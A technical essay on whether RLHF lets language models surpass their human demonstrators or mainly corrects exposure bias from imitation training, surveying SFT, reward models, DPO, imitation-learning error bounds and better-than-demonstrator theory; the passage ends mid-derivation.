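# Does RLHF let a model exceed human demonstrators, or does it only correct distribution shift from human data?

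## The two views and what "better than the humans" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and it became widely known through the chatbot ChatGPT. Developers usually apply it to a language model that has already learned to imitate examples written by people, who are called demonstrators. People called annotators compare or rate outputs, and the same person may do both jobs.

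People generally prefer a model's answers after RLHF to those it gave when it had only been trained to imitate human demonstrations. One explanation is that human judgements contain information that demonstrations lack, so the model can learn to do the task better than the demonstrators. A competing explanation is that the imitation-trained model did worse than the demonstrators because the conditions of its training differ from the conditions of its use, and RLHF mostly corrects this mismatch.

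RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, places it between imitation training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. If a model beats people at mathematics after that last stage, we learn little about the effect of human feedback.

### How the pipeline works

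The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. SFT teaches the model to predict each answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It minimises

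$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the demonstrator wrote before it. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, which is the model seen as a rule for choosing the next token. During SFT the text in $y_{<t}$ always comes from a person.

Next the contractors ranked model outputs, between four and nine for each prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score $r(x, y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

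$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead for $y_w$ gives about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two ratings estimates each player's chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

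Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored zero on average. A policy with a positive average score is therefore better than the average human answer by the reward model's scoring, but the reward model may be wrong. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70 per cent of the time.

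In the last stage the policy writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

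Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The KL penalty is included because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy under optimisation starts to produce answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data, and the reward model may score these inaccurately even if it is accurate on the answers in that data.

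During RLHF, the model trains on its own text instead of human text, and it learns to increase a score instead of imitating human examples. Much of the dispute is about which of these changes explains the improvement.

Two other methods use the same comparisons. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. It samples $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used it with $n = 16$ to see whether gains came from having a reward model at all or from the type of optimisation.

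Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. When one puts this into the Bradley-Terry formula the $Z$ terms cancel, because both answers share a prompt. What remains is a loss that applies to the policy directly:

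$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average runs over a fixed set of preference pairs, so in its basic form DPO never asks the model for fresh samples.

In the exact solution with $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, a lead of 0.1 in reward makes an answer about seven times more probable relative to its rival than it was under the reference model. RLHF can therefore make a rare good answer the usual one, but it cannot produce an answer that the reference model would never write. This fits what the RLHF Book calls the elicitation view, that post-training draws out abilities the model already has.

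### The sceptic's question

By early 2024, people in the field were asking why they shouldn't drop the reward model and reinforcement learning if SFT works well enough. One way to answer is to check whether each training method can correct exposure bias and whether it can outperform its data. Exposure bias is the mismatch that arises because an imitator learns from human-written text but must continue text it wrote itself.

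| Method | Can it correct exposure bias? | Can it outperform its data? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) | Yes | No |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes |

IRL, the middle row, infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximise it. Because the policy acts for itself during training, it learns to recover from its own mistakes. But IRL typically looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrator appear nearly optimal, according to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). Maximising such a reward leaves the policy little room to improve on the demonstrator. RLHF gets its reward from comparisons, which can rank an answer above anything a demonstrator wrote.

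The sceptic accepts the table but doubts that the last "Yes" holds in practice. Surpassing the demonstrators requires an accurate enough reward and poor enough demonstrations. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) states this condition precisely. Both requirements may fail, because policies are known to exploit the errors of reward models and developers work hard to make demonstrations good. OpenAI, for example, screened its contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. If the demonstrations leave little room for improvement, much of RLHF's gain may come from repairing exposure bias. The sceptic interprets a published plot of reward scores for Meta's Llama 2 model in the same way.

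Builders of these systems have tended to take the opposite view. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. They also wanted non-experts to be able to teach the system. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is mostly about the method's problems, but it also describes RLHF as letting language models go beyond modelling their training data to produce text that evaluators rate more highly.

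### Four standards a model might exceed

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "better than the humans", which can refer to at least four different levels.

The lowest bar for "better than the humans" is the average demonstration. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its model, notes that even proficient annotators vary a good deal in how they write, and that SFT learns their bad answers along with the good ones. People are arguably more consistent when they compare two answers, so the reward model quickly learns to give the bad ones low scores. Removing the worst answers raises the average even if the model writes nothing better than what people have already written.

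A harder test is the best demonstrator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define it formally for a set of $k$ experts. If $R(f)$ is the average reward that a predictor $f$ earns, the model $\hat{f}$ "transcends" its experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$ when

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

Plain imitation cannot outperform the best expert in this setting. A perfect imitator reproduces the mixture of its experts, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$, so its expected reward is the average of theirs.

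Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs, gets round the proof without human feedback. Near zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable output. This amounts to a majority vote among the experts, in which scattered individual mistakes are outvoted. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and at a temperature of 0.001 it played at a rating of around 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the players it learned from, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the idea to three modes: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation.

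So the "No" for SFT in the table holds when a model samples at its training temperature, but not always at other temperatures. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF also narrows the range of a model's outputs, as lowering the temperature does. A study that compares an RLHF model with an SFT model at full temperature may therefore attribute to human judgement a gain that a lower temperature alone would have produced.

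A model can also exceed its best demonstrator without exceeding the best demonstrations in its data. Zhang and colleagues consider experts who each answer perfectly in one field and guess in all the others. A model that gives the experts' most common answer beats each of them overall, but it doesn't beat the best answer in its data on any single question.

"Better than the humans" can also mean better than anything the annotators could write. This is harder than beating their demonstrations, which a contractor with an extra hour might well improve on. *Llama 2* argues that RLHF makes it possible. SFT, it says, is capped by the writing ability of the most skilled annotators, whereas under RLHF the model can try kinds of writing that even the best of them would not attempt, and people can still judge the result, much as someone who cannot paint can criticise a painting. From this *Llama 2*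 conjectures ("We posit") that RLHF is fundamentally what drives the superior writing of language models, and it cites other work in support.

Demonstrations increasingly come from models rather than people. In the instruction-following half of the study by Kirk and colleagues, the SFT model learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. According to a textbook chapter published by Manning, outputs from stronger models have largely replaced human-written answers for this kind of training, though human data remains important at the frontier of capability. A model that outperforms such demonstrations has outperformed another model and would still need to be compared with people.

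The last level is what the annotators can correctly judge. It usually lies above what they can write, since telling a good answer from a bad one is "far easier" than producing a good one, according to the RLHF Book. Researchers call this the generation-verification gap, and the case for surpassing the demonstrators rests largely on it. The annotators' judgement also limits the model, because the reward model learns from their preferences. Where they prefer the wrong answer, more optimisation produces more wrong answers. A model might still exceed this level through something other than the comparisons, such as better pretraining.

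### Two kinds of distribution shift

"Distribution shift" also covers two things that studies do not always keep apart.

Exposure bias arises when a model trained to continue human text has to continue its own. In SFT, the model predicts the tenth word of an answer from nine words written by a person, but in use it predicts that word from nine of its own. If one of those nine was odd, the model is in a position that its training never covered. It can then make further errors, and imitation theory can bound how fast they accumulate. More SFT may not help much, since *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that fine-tuning on demonstrations barely reduced the bias.

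The other shift is in the prompts, as when a model trained to summarise Reddit posts is given a news article. Kirk and colleagues tested this case with 7-billion-parameter models trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and about 64,000 human comparisons. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries of both Reddit posts and newspaper articles. RLHF beat SFT on both, and they concluded that overall it generalises better, particularly as the gap between training and test data grows. They add that the results are more nuanced for measures of generalisation itself, as distinct from raw performance.

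This isn't evidence about exposure bias, or that RLHF surpasses people. An SFT model can fail on news articles because it wasn't trained on any, even if it handles its own prefixes well. And a model that summarizes news articles better than another model may still summarize them worse than a journalist.

### What the annotators are there to do

Even with the level fixed, what "better than the annotators" means depends on what the annotators' judgements are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for these judgements. It addresses how developers should design their pipelines, but the distinction is also relevant here.

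Annotators may be stand-ins for the designers, a role that Coyne calls extension. Their task is to answer as the designers would if they had the time, and the designers may overrule them freely. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. A model is then better than its annotators if its answers are closer than theirs to what the designers would say. This is quite possible, since averaging over many annotators removes individual mistakes. But it would be odd to say that such a model had better judgement than the designers, because their preferences are the standard.

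Annotators may instead provide evidence about something independent of them, such as whether a medicine's dosage is correct. "Better" then has its ordinary meaning of being right more often. Expertise matters in choosing these annotators, and a developer who disagrees with them has a reason to reconsider. Annotators can also provide evidence about what a community finds offensive, and a model does better than an annotator if it predicts the community's view more accurately. Coyne's example of annotators as sources of evidence is a 2022 Anthropic project that let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

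In the third role, annotators have the authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public might on a question where reasonable people disagree. Their verdict is itself the standard, so a model cannot be more correct than they are. It can still write answers that they approve of but could not have written. The fourth standard no longer applies, because the limit of what they can correctly judge has no clear meaning here.

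Real projects mix these roles. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told whose idea of harm to apply. A preference rate from such a project combines different kinds of judgement, and the model may have surpassed its annotators in factual accuracy while only learning the tone the company prefers.

### What each view predicts

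Suppose RLHF did nothing except correct exposure bias, and did it perfectly. The model would then write like its demonstrators, with the same range of quality. On the kind of prompt used in training, a judge comparing one of its answers with a fresh demonstration would prefer the model's answer half the time. A 50% win rate is therefore the most that correction alone can achieve. Some developers aim for that level on purpose. The 2024 work on demonstration-guided training rewards the model for matching the scores of human demonstrations so that it does not optimize for higher ones.

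The correction view therefore allows large gains over the SFT model but none over the demonstrators. It also implies that the gains should grow with the length of the answer, since the model has more of its own text to build on and more chances to go wrong. A reward inferred from demonstrations alone should then do nearly as well as one fitted to human comparisons. If RLHF instead lets models exceed the demonstrators, some of the gain should remain on short answers, where there is little room to drift. The gain should also depend on how well the annotators judge, and stop where they can no longer tell better answers from worse ones.

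Many of the best-known results cannot separate these predictions, because they compare the RLHF model with another model. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and to GPT-3 with helpful examples in its prompt 71 per cent of the time. Both views predict this. A better test is a fair comparison with human work, which requires demonstrators who made a real effort, judges who are not swayed by length and polish, and an SFT model at low temperature as a control. If judges prefer the RLHF model's answers to the human ones more than half the time, the repair of exposure bias cannot be the whole explanation. Something else must account for the rest, whether the annotators' ability to pick out answers they could not write or knowledge from pretraining that the demonstrators never had.

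## Theory of how imitators drift

Robotics researchers studied exposure bias before it became a concern for language models. They call SFT behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to predict the action an expert took in each situation. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that a clone's total error can grow with the square of the task's length. Much of the theoretical case for the correction view goes back to this result.

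### The compounding-error bound

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, with 0 being best. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. The clone trains only on situations, or states, that the expert visited. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at step $t$ of an expert's run, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps.

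Until the clone makes a mistake, it visits the states that the expert would visit. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that mistake it may be in states that the training data never covered, and nothing in its training limits what it does there. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which makes $T-t+1$ steps in all. Summing over the possible times of the first mistake gives

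$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ counts the chances to make a mistake. The other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

If a clone disagrees with the expert once in a thousand steps on the expert's states, then for a 200-step task $T^2\epsilon = 200^2 \times 0.001 = 40$, which is a fifth of the highest possible cost.

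A clone does this badly only if its whole 20 per cent chance of erring falls on the first step, the mistake cannot be undone, and every step after it carries the full cost, which gives $0.2 \times 200 = 40$. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the run, the total is about 20, because a late mistake has fewer steps left to spoil. A sequence-prediction example that Kääriäinen published in 2006 has an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes, which gives about 18 with these numbers. In both cases the total still grows quadratically with the length of the run as long as $\epsilon$ is small.

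### Relabelling the learner's own states

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). DAgger first trains a policy by ordinary imitation and lets it act. The expert then labels every state the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these labels to the original data, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle. The policy therefore learns what the expert would do in the states that its own mistakes lead to.

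To see why this helps, let $\epsilon$ be the rate of disagreement on the *learner's* states. Imagine that the learner controls the first few steps of a run and then hands over to the expert. If the handover comes at the start, this is simply an expert's run, and if it comes at the end, it is the learner's. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action. The change costs nothing when the two policies agree. When they disagree it costs at most $u$, defined as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Moving the handover through all $T$ steps gives

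$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon$$

If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. With $u = 1$, the extra cost in the example is $200 \times 0.001 = 0.2$ instead of 40. But if a single mistake ruins the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound returns to 40. The reduction from 40 to 0.2 therefore depends on whether mistakes are recoverable, as well as on the training method. It also assumes that the learner can match the clone's error rate on the expert's states, even though the learner's own states are more varied.

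Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. A clone trained on human driving kept falling off no matter how many laps it was given, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no examples of recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about one lap of data per round, the learner no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., clones often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well in advance, so its runs never included standing right next to an obstacle.

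Applying DAgger to text would require people to supply the next word for huge numbers of half-finished model answers, whereas RLHF only requires them to compare finished ones.

### Does the bound describe text?

A language model that picks an odd word may still write a good next sentence, unlike a kart, which stops making progress once it leaves the track. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this on a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. If continuing its own words harms a model, it should write noticeably better after a human-written prefix. Human prefixes improved automatic scores for quality and diversity by about 1 per cent at most, and the advantage did not grow as prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Crowdworkers rated the quality of continuations 3.61 out of 5 after 60 words of human text and 3.59 after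 60 of the model's own. Ratings of how well the continuation fitted its context differed by about 3 per cent, but the model's prefixes were also worse to begin with.

Next, He and colleagues deliberately damaged the prefixes. Replacing 30 per cent of the words with random ones lowered the scores by around 10 per cent, so the measure does respond to large mismatches. When they shuffled the words of a human prefix, the model soon returned to reasonable prose, which they call self-recovery. This contradicts the assumption behind the worst case, that one mistake spoils everything after it.

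They acknowledge that a model ignoring its context and picking words by overall frequency would pass their test perfectly, because no prefix could make it worse. The test is also a weak measure of truthfulness, since a fluent continuation of a false statement may add more false statements.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion by adding up errors over much longer texts. At each token, they measured how far a model's probabilities were from those of a reference writer. The total over $T$ tokens should be $T\epsilon$ if errors do not accumulate and $T^2\epsilon$ in the worst case. Nobody knows a human writer's exact probabilities, so they used GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the reference. They tested the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, which continued 20,000 prompts up to a length of 512 tokens.

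The accumulated error grew nearly quadratically with length. Its size depended heavily on how the model chose its words:

| Way of choosing the next token | Error beyond the no-accumulation level | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, which tracks several likely continuations | 70% | 81% |

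Human text had about 3 per cent repetition. These figures show drift, but far less than the worst case. An excess of 70 per cent means 1.7 times the no-accumulation level, whereas the upper bound at these lengths is several hundred times that level. The reference model is also a weak point, because it is a fine-tuned GPT-2 that may itself predict badly after strange text.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different conditions. He and colleagues sampled at random and examined the next 20 words, while Arora and colleagues summed errors over hundreds of tokens and found the largest effects when the model did not sample. Both used models that were tiny by current standards and had no SFT on demonstrations, so neither study gives a figure for a modern chatbot.

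Arora and colleagues found that a model's loss on human text correlated almost perfectly with its average error per token (0.9997) but only weakly with its accumulated error (0.40), so a developer who watches only the SFT loss could miss drift. They also found that low temperatures, which helped the chess model outplay its teachers, made GPT-2 repeat itself. An SFT model at low temperature may therefore be a poor control in open-ended writing, and a fair test should try several temperatures.

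### When next-token training need not drift

The quadratic bound limits how much damage a given $\epsilon$ can do. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead analyzes how much damage remains after training on $n$ demonstrations with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses.

Their analysis relies on the fact that the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. Minimising the loss therefore fits a distribution over complete answers, even though training proceeds token by token. Let $R$ be the largest total reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the clone $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

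$$\text{expected reward lost relative to the expert} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task does not appear. The corresponding bound for training that merely counts wrong actions has an extra factor of $T$.

The proof uses the probability that the clone and the expert disagree *anywhere* in a run. This probability is the same on the expert's states and the clone's, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. Switching from one set of states to the other therefore adds no penalty.

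In the earlier example, the clone had at most a 20 per cent chance of making any mistake in 200 steps. Suppose the task doubles to 400 steps. At a fixed error rate of one in a thousand, the old bound rises from 40 to 160. Under the newer analysis, the same number of demonstrations can keep the chance of any mistake at 20 per cent, because longer demonstrations also contain more information. The bound then only doubles, from 40 to $0.2 \times 400 = 80$. If the whole answer gets a single score between 0 and 1, much as a reward model scores it, the expected loss is at most 0.2 at either length.

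Foster and colleagues assume that the clone uses the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, and that some policy available to it matches the expert exactly. Human writers also vary their wording, which slows learning, so the loss shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. If each answer receives a single score, the loss still does not depend on length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, clones did no worse on longer tasks. In simplified tests on text, length had a small effect, though the results were less clear.

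They also prove that no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can improve on this guarantee for all sets of policies. Consulting the expert can still help for particular sets, and they accept that it may have practical benefits the theory does not capture. Even so, the quadratic bound alone does not imply that SFT must drift badly.

The condition most likely to fail for language is that the model can match the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when it cannot, a situation known as misspecification. A small model trained on the text of a much stronger one is an example. They measure the gap between model and target by the squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$, which is zero when two distributions over whole texts are identical. In some of these cases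 the best available model is within $\epsilon^2$ of the target, while next-token training produces a model whose distance is at least of the order of

$$\min(1,\; \epsilon^2 T)$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how closely the best model fits, rather than an error rate. If that model has a squared distance of 0.0001 and texts run to 1,000 tokens, next-token training may settle on a model with a squared distance around 0.1. Drift therefore grows with text length again, and more data does not remove it.

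Changing the loss helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective made of separate losses for each token, including those used in interactive imitation, can suffer an error factor that grows at least in proportion to sequence length. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the known method for extracting it is impractical. For a simplified class of language models, they also show that no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth altogether, under a standard assumption from cryptography.

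RLHF scores whole answers, so the theorem about per-token losses does not cover it. RLHF could therefore correct something that SFT cannot, but this does not prove that it does. Current theory suggests that drift occurs mainly where the model cannot reproduce what the demonstrator does.

### Correction by letting the learner act

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can correct drift without new labels from the expert. The current policy completes whole runs on its own, and the reward function is adjusted to score the expert's runs higher than the policy's. The policy then trains to raise its reward. In one well-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning, a second network is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy trains until the network can no longer do so. When the policy drifts into states unlike the expert's, the network easily distinguishes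 the two and the policy's reward falls.

For a robot, this requires a simulator or many real trials. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, points out that it is easy for text, since the next state is the existing text plus one more token. He describes RLHF as a form of IRL that exploits this. In his view, RLHF beats SFT whenever IRL beats behavioral cloning, by reducing compounding errors.

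Sun supports this with the contrast between the $T^2\epsilon$ and $T\epsilon$ bounds, which does not transfer directly to SFT and RLHF. The smaller bound assumes that an expert correctly labels the states the learner visits. In RLHF a reward model replaces the expert, and it may be wrong about the unusual text that a drifting policy produces. Foster and colleagues showed that the larger bound is too pessimistic for the loss SFT uses. Sun's argument is strongest when the policy cannot match its demonstrators and the reward model is still accurate on the text the policy produces instead.

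Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The usual reason for letting a learner act is that it can observe its mistakes and learn to recover from them. A kart can steer back to the middle of the track, but a language model cannot take back a token it has added. Swamy and colleagues argue that unless the model can backtrack, the usual reason does not obviously apply. J. Andrew Bagnell, who co-authored both the quadratic bound and DAgger, is also a co-author of this paper.

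The size of $u$ depends on what people are judging. If they care about the readability of a long text, a clumsy phrase soon matters little and $u$ is small. If one invented dosage makes a medical answer useless, later sentences can't repair the answer, and $u$ is as large as it can be. A model can write that its previous line was wrong, which counts as recovery if only the final answer matters. Some researchers have also given models a backspace to delete what they have written.

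The objection also does not rule out one benefit of training a policy on its own answers. Even if recovery is impossible, the policy can learn to *avoid* a bad opening, because answers that begin that way receive low scores. Swamy and colleagues propose a different explanation for the success of RLHF, based on the generation-verification gap.

### A mismatch of knowledge

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman of OpenAI described another mismatch that can affect the first word of an answer. Goldberg (2023) wrote up the argument and extended it. The argument concerns questions, such as what commonly causes flu, that a model must answer from what it learned in pretraining rather than from a document in the prompt.

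Suppose a demonstrator writes a correct answer to such a question. If the model already has the relevant fact, SFT teaches it to use that fact when asked. If the model lacks the fact, SFT still raises the probability of the demonstrator's answer. The model may just memorise this one answer, which does little good or harm. But SFT is meant to teach habits that carry over to new questions, and this example could teach the model to give confident, specific answers without the knowledge to support them. Developers cannot easily leave such examples out, because they do not know exactly which facts the model has.

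The demonstrator uses information that the imitator lacks, so this case resembles the misspecification that Rohatgi and colleagues studied. However, the harm can arise even in a short answer.

Feedback on the model's own answers works differently. Invented answers are usually wrong, so over many questions they earn low scores, and the policy learns to rely on what it knows or to abstain. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. If these are 1, 0 and −4, an answer that is correct with probability $p$ earns on average

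$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

which beats abstaining only when $p$ is above 80 per cent. A demonstration cannot set such a threshold unless its author knows how likely the model is to be right.

Goldberg notes that a model that never writes "I don't know" gives the scorer no abstentions to reward, so it may first need some SFT on abstaining. He adds that training may make the model abstain too often, and that good reward values are hard to choose. He also applies the argument to open models trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may learn to make up facts that only ChatGPT had and to decline questions they could have answered.

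Goldberg's claim that the argument "provably holds" is too strong. The argument assumes that a model trained to imitate facts it doesn't know will learn to invent new ones. This is a claim about how models generalise, and only experiments on unfamiliar facts can settle it. The remedy also depends on a scorer who can recognise a wrong answer.

If Schulman is right, a gain from RLHF on short answers doesn't by itself show that a model has surpassed its demonstrators. The gain could come from the model no longer making up one-word answers, and the model may still answer fewer questions correctly than its demonstrators would. Short answers seemed to separate the two views because ordinary drift develops only over long ones.

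### Why correction stops at the demonstrator's level

All the guarantees for imitation compare the learner with the expert. DAgger's bound is $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$, where $J$ is cost and $\pi^*$ is the expert. Perfect training reduces the last term to zero. The learner then takes the expert's action in every state it reaches, so its cost equals the expert's. Foster and colleagues state that their expert need not be optimal, so even a perfect clone may perform poorly if the expert does.

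For text, one can show this with the Hellinger distance. Let $r$ be any score between 0 and 1 for a complete answer, and let $P_{\hat\pi}$ and $P_{\pi^*}$ be the distributions of answers from the learner and the demonstrator. Then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]\,\big| \;\le\; D_H\big(P_{\hat\pi},\, P_{\pi^*}\big)$$

Rohatgi and colleagues use one direction of this inequality to show that a good imitator cannot score much worse than its demonstrator. Because the distance is symmetric, the inequality also implies that the imitator cannot score much better. As imitation improves, the right-hand side approaches zero and the two average scores converge. This holds for every score, including one that perfectly captures what people want. The same limit applies to adversarial imitation, where training is complete when nobody can tell the learner's answers from the demonstrator's.

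An imperfect imitator can beat its expert by accident if one of its departures from the expert's behavior is an improvement. DAgger and behavioral cloning don't encourage this, because they count every departure as an error, even one that improves the result.

Learning to abstain has a similar limit. When the demonstrator can answer a question and the model cannot, "I don't know" is better than a made-up answer but worse than the demonstrator's answer. The model could outperform the demonstrator on a question where it has a fact that the demonstrator lacks, but training can reward this only if the scorer can recognise a correct answer that the demonstrator did not write.

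## Theory of how a learner can surpass its teacher

Imitation stops at the demonstrator's level because its training objective penalises every departure from the demonstrator. A learner that maximises a reward can depart from the demonstrator wherever the reward is higher. Whether it then does better depends on how accurate the reward is and how far the demonstrator was from optimal.

### A condition for beating the demonstrator

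Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and Scott Niekum turned this idea into a theorem in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. An agent moves through states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ and collects a true reward $R^*(s)$ in each. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step, so the value of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^*(s_t)\right]$$

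Here $J$ measures reward rather than cost, so higher is better. The learner does not know $R^*$ and estimates it as a weighted sum of features, $\hat R(s) = w^T\phi(s)$, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be the internal activations of a neural network. Reward models for text often have this form. As Liu and colleagues describe, developers replace a language model's last layer with one that computes a single score from the model's internal features. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 such features.

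Two kinds of error matter. The reward error $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest difference between the true and the estimated reward in any state. The feature-matching error $\epsilon_\Phi$ compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with the best possible policy $\pi_{\text{opt}}$. For each feature, one adds up its discounted value over a run of each policy, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest gap between the two totals. Let $J(\mathcal{D})$ be the average value of the demonstrations. The theorem guarantees that the learned policy beats this average if

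$$J(\pi_{\text{opt}}) - J(\mathcal{D}) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

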